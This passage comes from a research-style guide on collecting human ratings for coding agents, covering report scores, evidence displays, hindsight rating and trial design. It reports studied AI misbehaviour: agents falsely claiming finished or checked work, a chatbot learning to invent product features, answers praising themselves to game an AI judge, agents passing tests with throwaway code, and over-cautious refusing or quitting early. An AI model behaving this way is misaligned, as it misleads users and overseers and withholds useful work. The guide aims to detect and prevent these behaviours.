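Both remedies discard useful information if the developer also wants honest reporting. In the opening example, both web forms have the same fault, and the second output is better mainly because its report identifies the untested step. Raters who never see the reports can't reward that warning.

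The form should therefore collect one score for the work and another for the report. To test such scores, Yang and colleagues propose writing three reports on the same work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. The work score should be the same for all three, and the report score should be highest for the accurate one. The test includes a hedged report because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming nothing, even when it has made real progress. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether training on separate scores makes agents more honest without making them less productive.

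How much the report should count depends on how often raters catch a false one. Suppose finished work earns 1 point and unfinished work earns 0. An accurate report adds w points, and a false claim of completion loses w. An agent that admits its work is unfinished gets w. If it falsely claims to have finished, it gets −w when the rater notices and 1 + w when the rater doesn't. If raters notice with probability d, honesty earns more on average when:

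w > (1 − d) / (2d)

Adding a report score is no substitute for helping raters catch false claims, because the report needs more weight as raters catch fewer of them. It needs a weight of 0.125 if raters catch 80% of false claims, 0.5 if they catch half, and 2 if they catch 20%. At a weight of 2, the report counts for twice as much as the work.

### Putting the evidence beside each claim

Beside each claim, the rater should see the commands the agent ran, their output and the files the agent opened. The actual output is more useful than a green tick. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker and reported, "All clean." It had filtered the output down to a line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). That line was evidence that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found a formatting error. In another case,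 an agent assured a user that a plugin would start normally. Its evidence was a 19-millisecond test with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin hung when the user tried it.

A record can be genuine without supporting the claim next to it. The table below adapts the questions that Yang and colleagues suggest for reviewers.

| Type of claim | What the rater should ask | What the tool should show |
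|---|---|---|
| The work is complete | Which requirements did the agent test, and under what conditions? | The requirements, the tests run and anything left untested |
| A check passed | What did the check report? | The full output, including warnings |
| A result applies to this version | Did the agent test the version it is delivering? | The version tested and the version delivered |
| A fault had a particular cause | Could something else have caused it? | Tests that rule out other causes |

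Yang and colleagues present these displays as proposals and haven't tested their effect on readers' decisions. The closest test comes from fact-checking. Jain and colleagues asked people recruited online whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of its work.

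They focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. It judged only 60.5% of these correctly, so people had good reason not to trust it blindly.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

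*Results from Jain and colleagues*

Quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The full version helped more in the first case but misled people in the second, even though the page warned in several places that its information could be misleading.

The benefit of the quotations didn't last. In a later round with raters from the same pool, people working alone were 82.7% accurate on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full version with a confidence score made raters worse. A developer who adds evidence to a form should therefore keep comparing it with a plain version as raters gain experience.

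Evidence also helps more with some errors than with others. In *Bias in the Loop*, the table containing the right answer was on the same screen as the AI's suggestion. People caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of emissions reporting rules to recognise. A rater will probably notice "No commands run" next to "The new field works," but might not notice that none of the passing tests saves an address, so the requirements need their own place on the form.

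### Using AI to find the evidence

The record of an agent's work can run to thousands of lines, so it makes sense to have an AI find the relevant ones. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, lists the checkable claims in an agent's report and compares each with the record. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its reasons and the evidence.

FaithDetector, the guided method, had a macro-F1 score of 93.06%, about 13 points higher than a one-line request to the same model. Its biggest advantage was in finding unfaithful claims, of which it caught 86.98%, compared with 59.71% for the simple request. When it flagged a claim, it was right 90.93% of the time. For example, it flagged an agent's report that a list had "infinite scroll", because users had to press a "Load more" button.

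Those rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught about 420 and missed about 60. It also flagged about 40 claims that the human annotators had accepted, including one where the agent hadn't confirmed that a file existed that a successful installation normally creates. The annotators worked from the same written records as the tool, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

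About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector left unflagged were unfaithful. A rater who trusted unflagged claims would approve the unfaithful ones, and agents trained on the resulting labels could learn to make more claims of the kind the detector misses. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human judgments on AI critiques of agents' work, shows how a reasonable way to save effort can leave missed errors unnoticed. Its annotators reviewed only runs in which an AI judge had flagged at least one error, so they could find false alarms but never looked at the runs the judges had passed.

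Raters may also accept the tool's verdicts without checking them. Jain and colleagues' results suggest showing raters the lines that FaithDetector found but hiding its verdict until they have marked the claim. The tool should do this for every claim, flagged or not. This arrangement has not been tested on agents' reports. The choice of raters may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of its errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more correct suggestions.

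A developer can measure this kind of trust by planting mistakes in the tool's output. *EduPanel* (2026) did so with 12 experts, who scored teaching videos alone and then again with an AI's scores. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points, choosing errors that the experts could detect by watching the video. They told the experts to verify the scores but didn't mention the planted errors. On a form for coding agents, the developer could plant a "faithful" verdict next to a claim that the record contradicts.

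#### AI-written critiques

An AI can also critique the whole output, but a rater needs more judgment to use a critique than to use a list of relevant lines. The evidence on whether critiques help is mixed. Jain and colleagues cite research in which CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in other models' work, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

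Several trials in 2026 tested AI critiques of scientific papers, which are also long and hard to check. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and reviewers at a large AI conference rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Almost half (49.4%) agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

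*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The best-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time. The three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate but raised more significant issues. A rater could therefore use an AI critique as a list of things to check, knowing that perhaps one point in six is wrong.

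If every rater reads the same critique, their judgments may stop being independent. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique gave a paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped people see the same faults, or simply pulled their scores together. A developer who measured quality by agreement would count either as an improvement. Having some raters work without the critique would help distinguish the two.

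### Rating after the outcome

Even a well-designed form can ask for a rating too early. Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice may be delighted until it arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied exactly this kind of advice. Their method, hindsight simulation, shows raters a plausible outcome before asking for a judgment. It works as follows:

1. A customer with a particular need, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer can't.
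2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The rater compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out, and records which service was better.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these preference labels in the usual way.

The simulation in the third step must not depend on what the chatbot promised. If the simulating model treated a false statement about 8K resolution as true, it would simulate a happy customer. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of that model's instructions to prevent this. The simulation may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't influence it to get a higher reward.

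They scored the customer's true benefit, or utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the need scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,000 when an $800 television would have met the need scores 0.8.

When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together. In both cases, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and acted as the judge, and no people supplied the training labels.

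The researchers then tested chatbots trained in each way on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios and gave ratings from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
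| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

*Results from Liang and colleagues' human study*

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew what they had bought, so immediate ratings would not have shown the developer that one of them was misleading customers. The study is good evidence that hindsight changes ratings and that a model trained on simulated hindsight can serve real people better. It doesn't show how well the method works with human labels, or on tasks where the outcome is more complicated than whether a product has a feature.

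For coding agents, the developer can often base ratings on a real outcome. A script could try to save an address in each version of the web form and show the rater the result before they give a final score. The developer could also ask ordinary users for a rating after they have used the code for a day. Both proposals are untested, and a script can reveal only the faults somebody thought to look for.

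Rating with hindsight also rewards luck, because an agent that tests nothing and happens to be right gets the same outcome as one that checked everything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar point that buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Raters should therefore consider the outcome when they score the work, but score the report on what the agent knew when it wrote it.

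### One form, filled in by two raters

This example shows how such a rating form might work for the two agents that added an address field to a web form. The hurried rater spends 45 seconds on the rating form, and the careful one spends four minutes. Both raters are invented, and the rating form as a whole is untested.

| What the form asks, in order | What the rater sees | Hurried rater | Careful rater |
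|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: "The new field works" | No commands run | Record supports it | Record doesn't settle it |
| Second agent: "The form loads" | Page opened without errors | Record supports it | Record supports it |
| Second agent: "The existing tests pass" | Full test output, no failures | Record supports it | Record supports it |
| Second agent: "Saving an address is untested" | No attempt to save | Record supports it | Record supports it |
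| Can the user save an address? | A button that opens each version | Yes for both, without opening either | No for both; the database has no column for it |
| Can the user save an address, given this result? | An automatic test fails in both versions | No for both | No for both |
| Which output do you prefer overall? | The original closing messages | The first | The second |

Each rater gives the developer three labels, for the work, the reports and overall preference. Both raters correctly rate the work as a tie, because the automatic test has done the check that the hurried rater skipped. The careful rater's answers about the reports favour the second agent, since one of the first agent's claims has no support. The hurried rater marked every claim as supported, so those answers don't favour either report. The hurried rater still prefers the confident ending overall, and the usual form would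 have recorded only that preference.

The form also records why that last answer deserves less weight. The hurried rater never opened either version and marked "The new field works" as supported, even though the record beside it showed that the agent had run nothing. The tool could flag this immediately and prompt the rater to look again. Without the automatic test, though, the hurried rater would have said that both versions worked, and only the careful rater would have found the missing column.

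## Testing a new collection procedure before relying on it

Better feedback doesn't always produce a better model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model using rewards based on either about 3 tests per task or about 105. Zhang ran each version five times and kept everything else the same, including the 250 tasks. Many programs passed the smaller set of tests but failed the larger set, and 47.57% of these had real bugs. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher.

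Zhang's models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the study measured correctness, not how convincing the wrong programs looked. Still, a developer who adopts a new rating form can't assume that better labels will fix the model. To find out, the developer can train separately on labels from the old and new procedures and compare the results.

### A trial with three arms

The trial starts with one set of output pairs. The developer randomly assigns raters to three groups, or arms, and each arm judges every pair.

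| Arm | Form | Time and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Old | As usual |
| Extra time | Old | Same as in the new-form arm |
| New form | New | Whatever the new procedure allows |

Comparing the baseline with the extra-time arm shows the effect of extra time and money alone, and comparing the extra-time arm with the new-form arm shows what the form's design adds. A developer who tested only the old and new procedures might credit the form with an improvement that came from a longer time limit.

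*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows why the extra-time arm matters. Its researchers improved a reward model with labels from three procedures. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Giving raters guidelines and information about the task increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding tools such as search engines increased it to 3.2. But people who look things up probably also spend longer on each pair, so some of the last increase may come from the extra time rather than the tools.

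The same people labelled a different set of pairs under each procedure. In a preliminary test, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, more than the gain from the simplest procedure. Using the same pairs for every procedure, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did in their delivery game, avoids this problem.

Raters given extra time and pay may not check more, so the developer should measure the checking rate in each arm, using records of which files raters opened and their results on gold pairs in which the wrong output looks better. If the rate is no higher in the extra-time arm than in the baseline, the trial hasn't tested the effect of more effort.

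The developer then trains a reward model on each arm's labels and uses each reward model to train a policy, the model that produces the outputs. All the policies should start from the same model and train with the same tasks, automatic tests and length limits. If the new form collects separate scores for the work and the report, the first comparison should use only overall preference, because the old form doesn't collect those scores.

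A developer could run a pilot on existing data. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two experts and two crowdworkers, with the time each person took. The developer could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', then check whether each model prefers confident endings. But experts also know more than crowdworkers, so any difference between the models might not come from effort.

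### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of outputs that match a known answer or pass a full set of tests |
| False approval rate | Share of wrong outputs that raters judge to be right |
| Overclaiming | Share of runs whose report makes a claim that the agent's record doesn't support |
| Disclosure | Share of unfinished runs whose report says what is missing |
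| Cost per label | Total spending on raters and quality control, divided by the number of usable labels |

New raters should judge all the policies' outputs on the same form, without knowing which policy produced each output. If the developer used the new form to judge only the policy trained with it, false approval could fall because the form helps raters, even if the policy was no better. Wen and colleagues showed each evaluator a question only once, because people might judge it more accurately the second time.

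They also calculated false approval only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, a model that learned to solve the easier problems would be left with errors on harder ones, which raters might find harder to spot. With three arms, the developer can calculate the rate on tasks that every policy got wrong, and also report it for all wrong outputs.

Rates of overclaiming also depend on which runs the developer counts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36% of all runs and Claude Fable 5 in 39%. Among incomplete runs, the figures were 59% and 73.6%. Fable 5 finished more often, but when it didn't finish, it was more likely to claim that it had. The developer should report both rates.

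The known answers need testing too. The researchers confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect planted in that benchmark, and stopped reporting it once they removed the defect.

At $20 an hour, a two-minute label costs $0.67 and an eight-minute label costs $2.67, so the same budget could buy four times as many of the cheaper labels. To compare the two procedures at equal cost, the developer could train another policy on a random quarter of the new-form labels. If that policy still does better than the baseline, the new procedure is worth its price.

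### How many judgments the trial needs

After training on the two simplest tests, Wen and colleagues' programming model had a false approval rate of about 48%. Suppose a developer hopes that a new procedure will lower such a rate to 38%. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, the number of wrong outputs needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

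Here p₁ is 0.48 and p₂ is 0.38, so n is about 380. The formula assumes independent judgments, but some raters approve more than others. If each rater judges m wrong outputs and the correlation between one rater's judgments is ρ, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 720 judgments from 72 raters. Adding an equal number of correct outputs, so that raters can't do well by rejecting everything, brings the total to about 1,440 judgments per arm.

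Separating the effect of the raters' extra effort from that of the new form's design requires more judgments. If extra time accounts for half of the ten-point fall, the form accounts for the other five points. Detecting a fall from 43% to 38% requires about 1,500 independent judgments of wrong outputs per arm, or nearly 2,900 if the judgments are correlated to the same degree as before.

These numbers are also based on the assumption that training the same model twice gives the same result. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three training runs with the same reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one measure of behaviour. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two rewards under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between repeated runs was about twice the sampling variance, which is the only uncertainty the usual error bars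 include.

If that ratio held here, a trial with one policy per arm and 720 judgments would have about a 37% chance of detecting the ten-point fall. Training five policies per arm and collecting about 1,200 judgments of wrong outputs, spread across the five, would restore the chance to roughly 80%. A few more runs would be safer, because five are not enough to estimate the variation well.

### Side effects of rewarding caution

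A policy can overclaim less and still be worse to use. The trial should therefore test for four side effects.

| Side effect | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging on right answers | More doubt or "I don't know" on questions the model can answer | Questions where a direct answer is correct |
| Needless questions | The agent asks for facts that the user has already given | Complete requests with only one reasonable meaning |
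| Empty displays of checking | Reports mention more tests, but correctness doesn't improve | The agent's own tests, run on deliberately broken work |
| Refusal to finish | Reports are honest, but the agent finishes fewer jobs | Long tasks that the starting model can complete |

#### Hedging and abstaining

There is good evidence that rewarding caution can make models too cautious. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model for recognising questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. They tried different penalties for saying "I don't know" when a question could be answered.

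| Version | "I don't know" to answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions | "I don't know" to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |

*Results from Liang, Zhai and Kang*

The version with no penalty did best on the unanswerable questions, but it also refused nearly twice as many answerable questions as the original model did.

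The right reward for abstaining depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 taught one small model to abstain on every medical question. With the same reward, another model abstained on 41.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though it also gave fewer correct answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes lowering the reward during training when the model abstains too often and raising it when the model abstains too rarely.

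The same problem affects models that check code. In *Honesty Is a Race*, two small models could either call a program correct or report a bug with an example that triggered it. When reporting a bug in a faulty program initially earned three times as much reward on average as calling it correct, the models learned to flag 93% and 87% of buggy programs. But they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. In another run, the researchers trained one of the models only on buggy programs, and within 30 steps it called every correct program buggy.

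Correct work therefore belongs in both the training data and the test. Handler and colleagues included health questions that models could safely answer directly, as a control for excessive caution. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, as Zhang did with a margin of 1.5 points. A small test could easily miss a real loss, so finding no significant loss isn't enough. If true accuracy is 80% in both arms, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 790 answerable questions per arm to have the same 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than five points.

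#### Needless questions

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask what the user meant. Rewarding them for asking could make them ask when they don't need to. A developer could measure how often this happens using the 425 of the paper's 1,000 test questions that have only one interpretation.

For longer tasks, *LHAW* (2026) defines a question as unnecessary if the task already states the answer, and redundant if the agent has already asked it. It also marks down an agent that asks at least three questions if those questions improve its performance too little.

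*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) builds a similar test into the reward. It compares the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the right answer with and without the user's reply. A question gets a higher reward if the reply raises that probability, so asking for information the model already has should get almost no reward.

#### Checks that can't fail

Rewarding a model for saying it checked its work can teach it to say so without checking. *OPD Before RL* measured this in a model that had first learned to imitate answers written to score well. By step 600 of training with an AI judge, the model mentioned the scoring criteria or praised its own correctness or completeness in 75.2% of its answers. One answer to a physics problem described a derivation it didn't contain, said it was "at least 7000 words long" and received full marks, while a competing answer with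 actual formulas scored 0.648 out of 1. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

Running a real test doesn't always catch errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to calculate how a structure moves. The agent's test allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed. The agent's program passed this test but failed all six of the researchers' checks. In 28.5% of the failed submissions in the study, the agent's check shared an error or an untested assumption with the work being checked.

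The simplest control is to break a copy of the work and run the agent's tests again. For the web form, the developer could remove the database column for the new address. If every test still passes, none of them checks whether an address saves.

Tests can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that check other agents' solutions. Some of these programs rejected valid solutions because they imposed conditions the task didn't justify. The agents often missed this because they had tried only solutions that met those conditions. The developer should therefore also try a correct solution that works differently from the agent's and check that it passes.

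#### Stopping early

An agent can also avoid false claims by declaring the job unfinished. Under the earlier scoring rule, finished work earns 1 point and the report adds or loses w, so an agent that stops early and admits it is sure of w points. If work that appears finished has a hidden fault with probability f, and raters notice with probability d, claiming success earns more on average only when:

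f × d < 1 / (1 + 2w)

Suppose the developer set the weight w at 2 because raters caught only 20% of false claims. If a better form raises that to 80% but w stays at 2, an agent earns more reward by stopping early whenever the chance of a hidden fault is above 25%. This would be a kind of overjustification, since the agent would give up useful work to look honest. Lowering w to 0.25 raises the threshold to 83%, and honesty still earns more reward. The developer should reset the weight whenever raters get better at catching false claims, and compare how often each policy finishes tasks that the starting model could complete.

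### When automatic checks should replace raters

If a program can reliably settle a question, such as whether an address saves or whether the agent opened a file, raters shouldn't have to answer it. An automatic check is easy to repeat, and a confident ending can't influence it. Raters can then spend their time on the remaining questions.

Automatic checks also need to be tested before they are relied on. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the researchers first counted 323 tests written by AI models as invalid, then found that 282 of them had failed because of a fault in the researchers' own software for running tests. Those tests had failed even on the reference program, which was supposed to be correct, so running every check on known correct work first would have exposed the fault.

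Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the short tests but failed the longer ones. The tasks with the most such programs were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (correlation 0.80).

Even sound tests can miss what the user wanted. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to build a software library, which is code for other programs to use. Agents with access to the tests passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, and either left the library unused or didn't build it. A person has to decide whether the work is what the user asked for, but a program can help by disabling the library and checking whether the tests still pass.

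Written scoring criteria have the same limitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong AI judges preferred the trained models when applying the criteria but the original models when comparing overall quality. No trained model won more than 37.6% of the overall comparisons. The judges were AI models, so the study doesn't show that people would agree, but it is a good reason to keep collecting some overall judgments.

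People still need to judge whether the requirements match what the user meant, whether the user could understand and maintain the work, and whether an untested risk is acceptable. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that less experienced developers report both the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most trouble reviewing the agents' work. The raters should therefore include people like the intended users as well as experts.

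### An acceptance checklist

An outside reviewer could use this list to decide whether a new procedure is ready for use.

| What should be true | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Raters checked the work | Checking rates for short and long tasks, records of opened files, and scores on gold pairs where the wrong output looks better |
| The known answers are right | Test results for each answer on correct work and on deliberately broken work |
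| The comparison is fair | A plan dated before the trial, the random assignment of raters, and identical training settings for every arm |
| The new form adds something beyond time and pay | Results for the extra-time arm |
| The result isn't an accident of one training run | Separate results for at least five policies per arm |
| Raters approve less wrong work | Judgments by new raters who didn't know the arm, with the number of raters and wrong outputs |
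| Agents report their work more honestly | Agents' records, with rates of overclaiming and disclosure for all runs and for unfinished ones |
| Agents haven't become too cautious | Results on answerable questions, complete requests and long tasks, with limits set in advance |
| Agents' own checks can detect faults | Results of those checks on broken work and on a different correct solution |
| The improvement justifies the cost | Total spending, the number of labels discarded, and a comparison at equal cost |
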